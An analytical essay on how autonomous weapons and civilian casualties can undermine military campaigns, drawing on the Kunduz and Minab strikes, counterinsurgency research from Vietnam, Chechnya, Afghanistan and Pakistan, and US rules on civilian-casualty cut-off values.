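# Keeping Autonomous Combat Forces from Winning Engagements and Losing the Campaign Through Civilian Harm

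## Autonomous forces, civilian harm and the aims of a campaign

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most navies have long used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and Russia and Ukraine now both have drones that pick their own targets on land. A group of autonomous weapons sent on a mission (an autonomous force) can destroy every target on its list and still damage the campaign, because the civilians it kills and the property it wrecks turn people against the side that sent it. Commanders of human troops already know this danger.

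An air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, is a well-documented case of civilian harm, although humans made every decision in it. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents enlisted nearby villagers to siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that video from a surveillance aircraft showed numerous people around the tankers, and that an informant assured the German colonel in command several times that all of them were insurgents. The American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused and ordered them to bomb. At 1.49 a.m. two 500-pound bombs destroyed both tankers and killed, among others, two brothers aged twelve and eight.

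Nobody has established how many people died. Official reports summarised by Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the Strasbourg court's work, put the civilian dead at 14 to 142 and the insurgent dead at 13 to 132. The German government paid 5,000 dollars per person to the families of 91 people killed. A parliamentary commission held an inquiry, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of the colonel. More than ten years after the strike, German officials were still defending the criminal investigation before that court.

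### Three levels of war

Military planners divide war into three levels. The tactical level is that of single engagements: a patrol, a bombing run, a fight for a bridge. At the operational level, a commander arranges many engagements into a campaign with a common aim, such as securing a province. The strategic level concerns the political result a government is fighting for, including the support of voters and allies. Planners assume that success adds up from one level to the next, so that winning enough engagements wins the campaign. The Kunduz strike fully succeeded at the tactical level, since both tankers burned. But it did harm at the operational and strategic levels, because it killed villagers in a province where the coalition's task was to help the Afghan government keep people safe, and it became a political affair in Germany.

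The American general Stanley McChrystal, who commanded ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, had described this danger two months earlier. In an order of 2 July 2009, reported by Garamone (2009) in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, he warned his troops against "the trap of winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats". He reasoned that ISAF was there to protect the population from the insurgents and that both sides were competing for the population's support, so a strike that alienated a village worked against the campaign's aim even if it killed fighters. The ICRC's extract, *Afghanistan, Assessment of ISAF Strategy*, records that his staff reviewed the coalition's guidance at all three levels that summer. His successor, David Petraeus, repeated the argument in a 2010 order published by CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region: "Every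 Afghan civilian death diminishes our cause."

Researchers have since tried to measure the effect that the generals claimed. Its size should depend on the campaign's aim. A force that relies on local people for information, or on a foreign parliament for its mandate, has far more to lose at the higher levels than a ship's crew shooting down missiles over open sea. The effect also depends on whom people blame. AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009) quoted a critic of the United Nations' casualty count, who pointed out that suicide bombers and roadside bombs killed most of the Afghan civilians who died, but that the Taliban had still become skilled at discrediting the coalition.

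### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that operators can watch and override, as long as the weapon can attack without their input. People still decide what kind of object the weapon may attack, and where and when, but they do so in general terms and before switching it on. The weapon then applies their description of the target to whatever its sensors find.

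The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, sees through its camera over a radio link and decides on each attack. Many recent drones are in between, because a human picks the target but software steers the last stretch of the flight. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* contrasts these with a Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators sent it towards a petrol station, where its onboard software chose which object to attack.

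A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who decides whether to attack. The best-known example is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. The article also says that a language model inside Maven, Anthropic's Claude, ranks the targets and drafts legal justifications for the strikes.

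The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters for civilians because it changes how an error can harm them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct because a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. In practice the distinction can be unclear. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire at the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Human approval also adds little protection when the person lacks the time or inclination to question the machine's proposals, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that such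 a person can become a passive approver.

Governments and scholars have argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon for more than a decade. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the proposals into a "standard" view, close to the American wording, and a "demanding" view that reserves the term for much more sophisticated machines. The standard view is broad enough to include landmines and radar-homing missiles, both decades old, and read literally it would cover a trained combat dog. The demanding view can be convenient for governments. Britain's defence ministry for years defined autonomous systems as ones able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The definition also determines which weapons a treaty would restrict, which is one reason the talks in Geneva have moved slowly.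 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's current push to put AI into weapons. The standard definition is the useful one for a commander worried about civilian harm, because the problem arises as soon as a weapon picks its own target, however simple its software.

### What the law requires and what commanders add

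Three rules of the law of armed conflict protect civilians from attack. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) quotes them from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

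Critics of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, doubt that a machine can comply with the first of these rules, distinction, because it may miss the subtle signs by which people tell a fighter from a bystander. Wood replies that distinction governs how people use a weapon, so a machine unfit for a crowded street may still be lawful to use in an empty sea. Wood defends these weapons, but the treaty's text supports him on the point that an attack can be lawful even when its planners expect it to kill civilians.

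A strike can therefore be lawful and still unwise. The proportionality rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to property, but not the anger of survivors or the votes of a distant parliament. It also depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, whereas the people harmed judge the attack by what happened. The Kunduz strike damaged the campaign even though German prosecutors dropped the case in April 2010. They believed the colonel's account that he had assumed only insurgents were present, and they judged the strike lawful under international law.

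Commanders try to close the gap with rules of engagement, their orders on when, where, against whom and with what their forces may use force. These rules must stay within the law but can be much stricter. McChrystal allowed the bombing of residential compounds only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in one, Garamone explains, troops could break contact and wait them out. McChrystal also forbade his soldiers to enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence. Petraeus went further. The law would have let a commander approving a strike accept some civilian deaths, but Petraeus required the commander to determine that no civilians were present. The two exceptions both concerned danger to coalition or Afghan troops.

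Orders of this kind work only if somebody checks that their conditions are met. On the night of the Kunduz strike, ISAF headquarters told the Germans that it could send aircraft only if troops were in contact with the enemy. It sent them after the colonel declared that troops were in contact, although they were not.

### Collateral damage and misidentification

Civilians die in air strikes for two reasons. Collateral damage is incidental harm from an attack on a real military target, as when the blast that destroys a weapons depot also brings down the house next door. Misidentification is when the attacker mistakes a civilian or a civilian object for a military target.

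The worst recent case of misidentification took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026); Military Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military facility, although satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. One intelligence analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database. Some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, for reasons that are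 unclear. This account comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon investigation, and Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026), treated the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the duty to take all feasible precautions.

Collateral damage and misidentification need different remedies because they have different causes. A commander can reduce collateral damage by using a smaller warhead, changing the direction of the attack, or waiting until the street is empty. At Minab a smaller warhead might have killed fewer children, but it would still have hit a school. A collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians near a target, helps little in such a case because it is based on the assumption that the target itself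 is military. Fresher information, a second independent source, and a person or program assigned to look for errors in the record all reduce misidentification. The two problems can easily overlap, as they did at Kunduz, where the colonel was right about the tankers but wrong about the people standing around them.

### Four features of an autonomous force

Human crews and planners caused the harm at Kunduz and Minab, so autonomy did not create the problem. But four features of an autonomous force change the scale of such harm and the means of controlling it.

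An autonomous force can attack faster than people can review its attacks. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, about one every minute and a half, with humans still in the process. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. When a weapon detects and attacks targets on its own, there is no pause for human review before each attack, and a force may repeat a mistake many times before anyone has looked at the first.

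Autonomous weapons that run the same software may well make the same mistake, because copies of one recognition program tend to misread the same object in the same way. Two human crews can also share a misconception, but they have different eyes and different experience, so one may notice what the other missed. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI systems are prone to fail in environments they were not designed for, and a whole force usually enters a new environment together.

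The force may also be out of contact. Autonomous weapons are often used because they can keep working where the enemy jams radio signals or signals arrive too late. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia flew with about five others, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. An operator who cannot reach a drone cannot call it back when he learns that the target is a school.

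Finally, an autonomous force has no soldiers of its own at risk, which could reduce or increase civilian harm. McChrystal and Petraeus both let their commanders protect troops in combat, and that exception covers some of the hardest cases, in which soldiers under fire call for a bomb on a house. A drone under fire doesn't need that protection, so its commander can order it to hold back or look again, even if that means losing it. But a commander with no casualties to fear may also send machines where he would never have sent people, and so start attacks that would otherwise not have happened.

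### The launcher example

In an invented example, an enemy has hidden 20 rocket launchers, each mounted on an ordinary truck, in the countryside around a town and is using them to fire on the advancing army's supply road. Another 2,000 trucks in the same countryside are civilian. They carry food, building material and people's belongings, and each has two people in it. From the air, a launcher under a tarpaulin looks much like any other loaded truck.

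The army's commander has armed drones that search the area, compare each truck with a stored description of a launcher, and attack any match without asking anyone. The tactical task is to destroy the 20 launchers. The campaign aim is to keep the supply road open for months, which requires the town's cooperation. The commander needs drivers who will work for the army, a council that keeps order, and residents who report where the enemy has hidden the next launcher. If a drone attacks a civilian truck that it mistakes for a launcher, the two people inside are victims of misidentification. If it attacks a real launcher while a civilian truck is passing, the harm to the people in that truck is collateral damage.

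## What civilian harm does to a campaign

The commander in the launcher example needs the town's cooperation, and he could lose it by killing people in civilian trucks. McChrystal and Petraeus restricted their own air strikes because they firmly believed that killing civilians loses local cooperation. Political scientists have since tested that belief, mostly in wars against insurgents, where both sides compete for the same villages and armies keep detailed records. Most of their studies support it, but studies of Russian shelling in Chechnya and American drone strikes in Pakistan do not. Good evidence from wars between states is much scarcer.

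### Routes from harm to failure

A force that kills civilians may drive survivors to join its enemy. Some join the insurgents for revenge, others for protection. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) describes the protection motive before testing it. If shells hit fighters and bystanders alike, staying out of the fight makes nobody safer, while joining an armed group offers some shelter.

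*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals suspected of helping the enemy, from indiscriminate violence, which targets a whole group or place. Selective violence can deter people because a villager can avoid it by refusing to help the insurgents, but refusing does not protect him from indiscriminate violence. A drone that mistakes civilian trucks for launchers has much the same effect on incentives as indiscriminate violence, even if its designers meant it to be selective, because it kills a driver for the shape of his load and he could not have prevented this by helping the army.

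An army fighting a hidden enemy also depends on informants, and people who have lost a relative or no longer trust the army may stop talking to it. In the launcher example, suppose the drones destroy all 20 launchers and the enemy then brings in four new ones a week. If residents report three out of every four and the army destroys those, eight launchers are left after eight weeks. If anger over the deaths of truck drivers cuts the reports to one in four, 24 are left, which is more than the enemy had at the start.

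Host governments and allies can damage a campaign more suddenly. A foreign force operates with the permission of the local government, and that government can restrict its operations or ask it to leave. Allied parliaments can withdraw troops or stop sending weapons, and voters at home can turn against the war.

Civilian harm can also hurt the enemy, and Lyall describes two ways this might happen. Heavy bombardment can empty the countryside of the people who feed and hide the insurgents and pay them taxes. In South Vietnam's Dinh Tuong province, villagers who hated the Americans also feared them and moved to government camps, so the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, lost ground. Under lighter bombardment, villagers may stay but blame the insurgents for drawing fire, and press them to stop attacking or go elsewhere. A commander therefore can't tell from theory alone which effect will be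 larger.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro made one of the first detailed attempts to measure the backlash against civilian harm, in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They compared Afghan districts where violence had followed similar trends until international forces harmed civilians in some of them. A typical incident led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Civilian deaths elsewhere in the country had no such effect, so they attributed the increase to local revenge rather than Taliban propaganda. The estimate depends on how well the districts were matched. If troops were more likely to harm civilians where fighting was about to get worse anyway, some of those six incidents would have happened regardless.

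The same team found no similar reaction in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro then used precisely located data from Iraq for 2004 to 2009 and reached a different result. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did so. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro 2014) later summarised this result for a general audience. The pattern varied with local politics. Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, did not turn against the insurgents for killing civilians, and religiously mixed areas did not turn against the Coalition. These two studies of the same war had overlapping authors and still disagreed, which is a reason not to treat any single estimate as a constant for planning.

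A count of attacks doesn't measure what civilians think. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed people in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces, the heart of the Taliban insurgency. Asking villagers there whether they support the Taliban puts them in danger and is unlikely to produce honest answers. The researchers instead asked people how much they liked a policy, such as a prison reform. They told some of them, chosen at random, that ISAF supported the policy, told others that the Taliban did, and mentioned no supporter to the rest. If people liked a policy more when told that the Taliban supported it, the difference measured their support for the Taliban.

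Villagers who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but those who reported harm by the Taliban did not become more favourable to ISAF. The experiment randomised only the wording of the questions, not the harm. People who already disliked ISAF may have lived where it fought most, or may have been readier to blame it for harm, and either would exaggerate the effect.

Researchers have also measured the loss of informants directly. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* uses declassified records of tips that Iraqis gave to Coalition forces, and reports that tips declined after government forces inadvertently killed civilians and increased after insurgents killed them. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, likewise reports that Afghans harmed by insurgents responded by giving intelligence to the security forces. These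 studies are more relevant to the launcher example than the attack counts are, because its commander depends on such tips. They don't show why tips declined. A resident may stop calling because he is angry or because he is afraid to be near soldiers, and an apology or compensation would help only in the first case.

### American bombing in South Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues had unusually good data for a war fought half a century ago. American district advisers regularly answered questionnaires about every hamlet in South Vietnam, and analysts used the answers to rate each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full insurgent control. Pilots recorded where they had bombed. The researchers followed more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969 and counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack came within two kilometres of its centre.

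The Americans bombed places because insurgents held them. Aircraft attacked near fully insurgent-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as near fully government-controlled ones, so a simple correlation between bombing and insurgent control would not show that bombing helped the insurgents. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among those under full insurgent control, 74 per cent of the ones bombed in September were still fully insurgent-controlled in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Among those under moderate insurgent control, about 39 per cent of the bombed hamlets had become contested or government-controlled by December, compared with nearly 50 per cent of the rest.

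Bombed hamlets did worse in all five July categories, although in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. One of the two was full government control, where American bombs had fallen near only ten hamlets. The result hardly changed after adjusting for population, terrain, wealth and conditions in the surrounding district. Each additional air attack raised by about 6 or 7 per cent the odds that a hamlet would be in a more insurgent-controlled category.

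Critics have long said that the hamlet ratings made the American war effort look more successful than it was. Kocher and colleagues reply that general optimism would not produce a difference between bombed and unbombed hamlets, and that different agencies collected the two sets of data. A more serious worry is that pilots may have known something that was not reflected in the ratings, such as the arrival of a fresh insurgent unit. In that case the hamlet would have got worse with or without the bombs. The researchers tried to rule this out with several statistical methods, and the result held under each one.

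Dell and Querubin studied the effects of American bombing in Vietnam by comparing hamlets with almost the same security score. The American command used a computer program to calculate each hamlet's score and round it to a whole number, which helped planners choose targets. Two hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were practically identical, but the program gave one a 2 and the other a 3. Dell and Querubin (2016) report in *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* that hamlets just below the rounding threshold were substantially more likely to be bombed than those just above it. Since the hamlets were otherwise similar, later differences between them were probably effects of the bombing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* reports that the bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

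This study is the best evidence that bombing populated areas strengthened the insurgents, because the rounding had nothing to do with what was happening in the hamlet. The result applies most directly to hamlets near a rounding threshold, and bombing might have had other effects in hamlets that were entirely safe or lost. The two Vietnam studies are also not independent of each other, since they cover the same war and rely on the same American system of rating hamlets.

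Dell and Querubin also compared areas on either side of the boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Marines placed soldiers in villages and promoted development projects, while on the other the Army concentrated on finding and destroying insurgents with heavy firepower. They found that the Army's approach "plausibly" led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Their caution is warranted because the two services differed in more than their use of firepower. They also note that their estimates do not show whether the Marines' approach would have served American aims better than staying out of the war.

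### Shelling in Chechnya and drones in Pakistan

Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks, although he had expected a clear case of backlash. He studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people and damaged or destroyed at least 583 buildings and farms. Most of the shells came from a base at Shali, whose gunners followed a Soviet practice called harassment and interdiction, firing at random times to make movement dangerous for insurgents. The rest came from Khankala, where drunken soldiers and accidents accounted for most of the firing. Lyall argues that the choice of village at both bases had little to do with what its people had done.

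He paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one, matching them on factors including population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison and recent violence. Then he counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The shelled villages therefore saw a decline that was larger by 0.51 attacks per village, or 24 per cent of their level before the shelling. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, as they would have if the fighters had moved there. Deadly strikes did not provoke more attacks than harmless ones.

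A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubted that harassment fire is ever truly random. An artillery officer told to fire at random may still favour a village that worries him. Lyall had foreseen part of this objection, so he matched villages on earlier insurgent attacks and Russian sweep operations as well as on geography. Matching can't correct for information the officer had but no newspaper or human rights group recorded, but most research on this subject has the same problem.

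Lyall's finding that shelling reduced insurgent attacks challenges the belief that civilian harm always backfires, but it is much narrower than it sounds. He estimates that the reduction saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen militiamen, while the shelling killed at least 265 civilians. He could not compare the shelling with an attempt to win people over, because the Russians made none. He calls the shelling morally abhorrent and a war crime, and he warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from what happened within 90 days.

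American drone strikes in Pakistan are closer to autonomous combat, although a human approved every target. Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), studied strikes from 2007 to 2011 in the tribal areas near the Afghan border. They found that militants carried out fewer and less deadly attacks around the time of a strike, and killed fewer tribal elders. If the strikes created new militants, the effect was too small to show up in the violence that followed.

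Shah's *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018) found little or no evidence that drone strikes drove militant recruitment. Shah drew on surveys and on interviews with 167 well-informed people from North Waziristan, the district that drones attacked most. His respondents pointed to political and economic grievances, harsh treatment by the Pakistani state and militants who forced young men to join. They may not have known why others joined, and those who opposed the militants might have preferred to blame causes other than the strikes. But they had lived under the drones, whereas much of the earlier argument about blowback rested on press reports and anecdotes.

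Neither Pakistani study shows that civilian deaths do a campaign no harm. A drone strike may kill a militant commander and two bystanders, and the loss of the commander can reduce attacks by more than the bystanders' deaths increase them. Johnston and Sarbahi measured the sum of the two effects. An army that killed the commander and spared the bystanders might have reduced attacks further. Likewise, in the launcher example, attacks on the supply road may well drop in the week after the drones destroy the launchers, even if the drivers' deaths anger the town.

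### What could reconcile the findings

Differences in what the researchers measured explain part of the disagreement. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. Attacks can fall as insurgent control grows, because insurgents who have just taken over a village have no need to attack anyone there. Kocher and colleagues prefer to measure control for this reason, and think it may explain why their result differs from Lyall's. A commander should choose the measure that fits his campaign aim. Attacks matter most if he only has to get a convoy through by Friday, but control and information matter more if he has to keep a road open for months, and the evidence of backlash is better for those two measures.

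The studies also cover short periods, from six weeks in the Afghan attack data to about three months in Chechnya and Vietnam. Fear may keep a village quiet for a season while resentment grows. Lyall looked for such a delay and found none. Attacks were most likely in the first two weeks after a strike and became less likely after that. But his data could not show a grievance that takes years to turn into violence. In Vietnam, Kocher found in separate work that total bombing since 1965 still predicted which villages the insurgents controlled in mid-1971.

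Another possible explanation is the enemy's organisation. According to Lyall, the Chechen insurgents fought mainly in small, poorly coordinated groups based in their own villages. Kocher and colleagues suggest that neighbours could restrain such groups more easily. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the village, so a single family could not force them out. The Chechen insurgents were also losing. Their numbers fell from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 at the start of the war to 500 to 750 active fighters by 2005, and people have less reason to turn to a disappearing group for protection.

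The effect of civilian harm also depends on whom residents blame. In Iraq, civilians seem to have held each side responsible for the people it killed, but in the Afghan villages that Lyall and colleagues surveyed, residents mostly resented the foreigners. Outsiders may start with less goodwill and lose it faster. Even a local army can't count on sympathy if residents see it as belonging to another ethnic group or party. Before using autonomous drones around a town, a commander would therefore want to know whom its people already blame for the war.

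No decisive test supports any of these explanations. The studies differ in all of these respects at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributes. Together they show that the effect of each death varies. The six extra incidents in an Afghan district can't be multiplied by the number of misidentified trucks to predict incidents in another war, especially if an autonomous force makes its mistakes within an hour rather than over months, as ISAF did.

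### Host governments, allies and voters at home

Research on political consent is much weaker, because governments make few decisions to give or withdraw it and each decision has many causes. Individual cases do show that civilian harm can lead a government to withdraw consent. In February 2013, after a NATO air strike killed ten civilians in Kunar province, the Afghan president Hamid Karzai forbade his own forces to request foreign air strikes in residential areas. Afghan troops lost support they had relied on while they were taking over more of the fighting.

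The Kunduz strike, and the attempt to play it down, damaged careers and took up a great deal of political attention in Germany, but did not end the deployment to Afghanistan. Franz Josef Jung, who was defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from the cabinet in November 2009 over information about civilian deaths that his ministry had withheld. The country's highest-ranking soldier also lost his post. But three months later parliament voted to raise the limit on troops in Afghanistan from 4,500 to 5,350.

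There is better evidence that voters react to the deaths of their own soldiers. *Losing on the Home Front?* is based on 26,776 survey responses from nine countries with troops in ISAF. Soldiers died at times unrelated to the survey schedule, so the study treats the timing of the interviews as close to random. Soldiers' deaths increased news coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal. The result does not cover the deaths of Afghan civilians, which may have moved European voters much less. An autonomous force has no soldiers to lose, so a government using one would not face this source of pressure and could continue a campaign for longer, including one that is steadily turning the local population against it.

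### Wars between states

Most of this evidence comes from insurgencies, and some of it does not apply to wars between states. A state at war conscripts its soldiers, so it does not depend on angry villagers to volunteer. Front lines separate the two armies, so most civilians never have to decide which side to help. But a state can retaliate when its people are attacked. Kocher and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who argued that killing an enemy's civilians can harden a whole society's resistance.

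Testing that claim is difficult. Researchers can compare thousands of hamlets within Vietnam, but a war between states has only two home populations, and everyone in them hears about a major incident within hours. After the Minab school strike, for example, researchers had no unaffected Iranian population to use as a comparison. Comparing many wars can also mislead, because governments often turn to attacking civilians when they are already in trouble, which makes such attacks look like a cause of defeat. Kocher and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found several wars in which the side that victimised civilians won.

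The results are most likely to carry over to conventional war where an army needs something from civilians. The launcher example fits this description whether the launchers belong to insurgents or to a regular army. The supply road runs past a town whose residents can report on either side, and the army has to operate near them for months. A war between states can closely resemble a counterinsurgency behind the front and in occupied territory.

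A country that depends on allies for weapons and money can also lose that support if the harm it does to civilians disgusts those allies' voters. No study discussed here measures how many civilian deaths that takes, and governments that want to keep supplying an ally have often found reasons to do so.

### Blame for killings by machines

If a machine chose the target, people might blame an army more for a killing because it did not bother to have a person check the target, or less because they attribute the death to a malfunction. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from surveys in which people far from any war read about a hypothetical attack.

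In one such experiment, reported in *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), Walsh found that participants still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome such as civilian deaths. They also held the weapon's designers and programmers responsible. These results give little reason to think a government could shift the blame to a machine, although people's answers about a hypothetical attack may differ from how they vote after a real one.

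Malle, Magar and Scheutz compared humans and machines more directly in *AI in the Sky* (2019). They presented participants with a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. In different versions, a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone made the decision. More than 80 per cent of the participants who were willing to judge a machine said that the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently. They saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his actions, and were less willing to excuse a machine on those grounds.

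A commander can learn more from both experiments about news readers at home than about the people his drones fly over. Apparently nobody has asked residents of a town attacked by autonomous weapons whom they blame, and the Afghan and Iraqi studies all concern killings that humans decided on. People on the ground may not know whether a human chose the target, since a drone that chooses its own target looks the same from below as one with a pilot. They may find out only afterwards, from the army's explanation or the enemy's.

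## Setting a limit on civilian harm

A harm limit is the expected number of civilian deaths, for one strike or a whole operation, above which a commander must get higher approval or stop. Commanders can't determine from research on backlash how many deaths a particular town will tolerate, but they still have to set a limit before launch, because their drones will not account for each strike's effect on the campaign and may be impossible to recall.

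### From the campaign aim to a number

A commander can begin with what the campaign needs from civilians. In the launcher example, he needs residents to report new launchers. By the earlier figures, he would face 16 more launchers after eight weeks if he lost their help. Suppose a drone finds a launcher beside a crowded market, and his advisers estimate a one-in-ten chance that striking it would turn the town against the army. The strike would remove one launcher but add an average of 1.6 over eight weeks. He would do better to wait until the launcher moves, even if his lawyers would approve the strike.

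He also needs a limit for the operation as a whole. His liaison officers meet the town council every week. They think the council would accept a few deaths if the army apologised and paid compensation, but would break off contact after between 10 and 20. He sets the limit at 8, below their lowest guess, because more people may die than his staff expects. The number is a judgement, and he should lower it if residents stop sending reports sooner than the officers predicted. A commander who needed the town's cooperation for only a week might set a higher limit, within the law.

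The legal rule of proportionality limits civilian harm, but it gives commanders no reason to cause as much as it permits. In May 2009, American aircraft killed at least 26 civilians in the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight. Military investigators judged the strikes lawful. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009) reported that they also recommended that troops under no direct or imminent threat treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success". A commander therefore has to obey the lower of two limits, one set by the law and the other by the needs of the campaign.

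### When restraint brings no advantage

Sometimes the campaign's limit is the higher of the two. Russian shelling in Chechnya killed hundreds of civilians and apparently reduced insurgent attacks. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) discusses British soldiers in the First World War who had to clear German troops out of French houses. Soldiers who threw grenades into a cellar without shouting a warning might kill a family hiding there, but the deaths would hardly affect the outcome of the war.

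The legal limit still applies in such a war. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes rules of engagement as a mixture of national policy, mission needs and international law, of which only the law stays the same from one war to the next. The proportionality rule protects civilians even when their deaths would not hurt the attacker's campaign.

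The moral objection to killing a truck driver is that he has done nothing to make himself a target, and it holds whether or not he would ever have reported a launcher. Felter, a retired special forces colonel, is best known for the strategic case for restraint, but he also calls limiting civilian casualties "always morally and ethically the right thing to do", in an interview listed in Carnegie Council's *Joseph Felter*. The strategic argument may persuade soldiers who aren't moved by the moral one. But a commander who uses only the strategic argument gives his staff a reason to drop restraint as soon as they think it no longer helps the campaign.

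### The American cut-off value

For years the American military expressed its limit as a single number, the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, or NCV. Adams (2017) defines it as the greatest number of possible civilian casualties from one strike that a decision maker may accept on his own authority. If the estimate is higher, a more senior person decides whether to strike.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the president or the defence secretary could set the limit on estimated civilian casualties for each operation. If they did not, the regional commander could. Staff classed any strike whose estimate exceeded the limit as sensitive and sent it up for review, in some cases as far as the president. The instruction allowed limits stricter than the law, for instance to respect a foreign partner's wishes, and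 did not restrict the right of self-defence.

The cut-off value seems to have begun as a way of getting strikes approved. Peter Gersten, who ran a Predator drone operations cell in 2001, told the trade publication Defense Daily that on the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. A military lawyer in Florida would not accept that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, so the general in charge held fire and Omar escaped. Some months later, the American command for the region held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander could cite one when a lawyer objected.

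The number varied widely. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Gersten recalled 30 for Osama bin Laden but usually zero for a low-level commander. In the war against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, it was zero for most targets until late 2016. General Joseph Dunford, then America's highest-ranking officer, defended this caution by saying "we are fighting the long fight" (Crawford, 2016). But the number was 10 or more in parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours.

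By Gersten's account, officers could also get the limit raised easily. As deputy commander for operations in that war, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The procedure may have restrained officers more than this suggests, since they may have dropped their weaker requests before calling a general. Still, a limit that a superior always waives does little more than record who made the decision.

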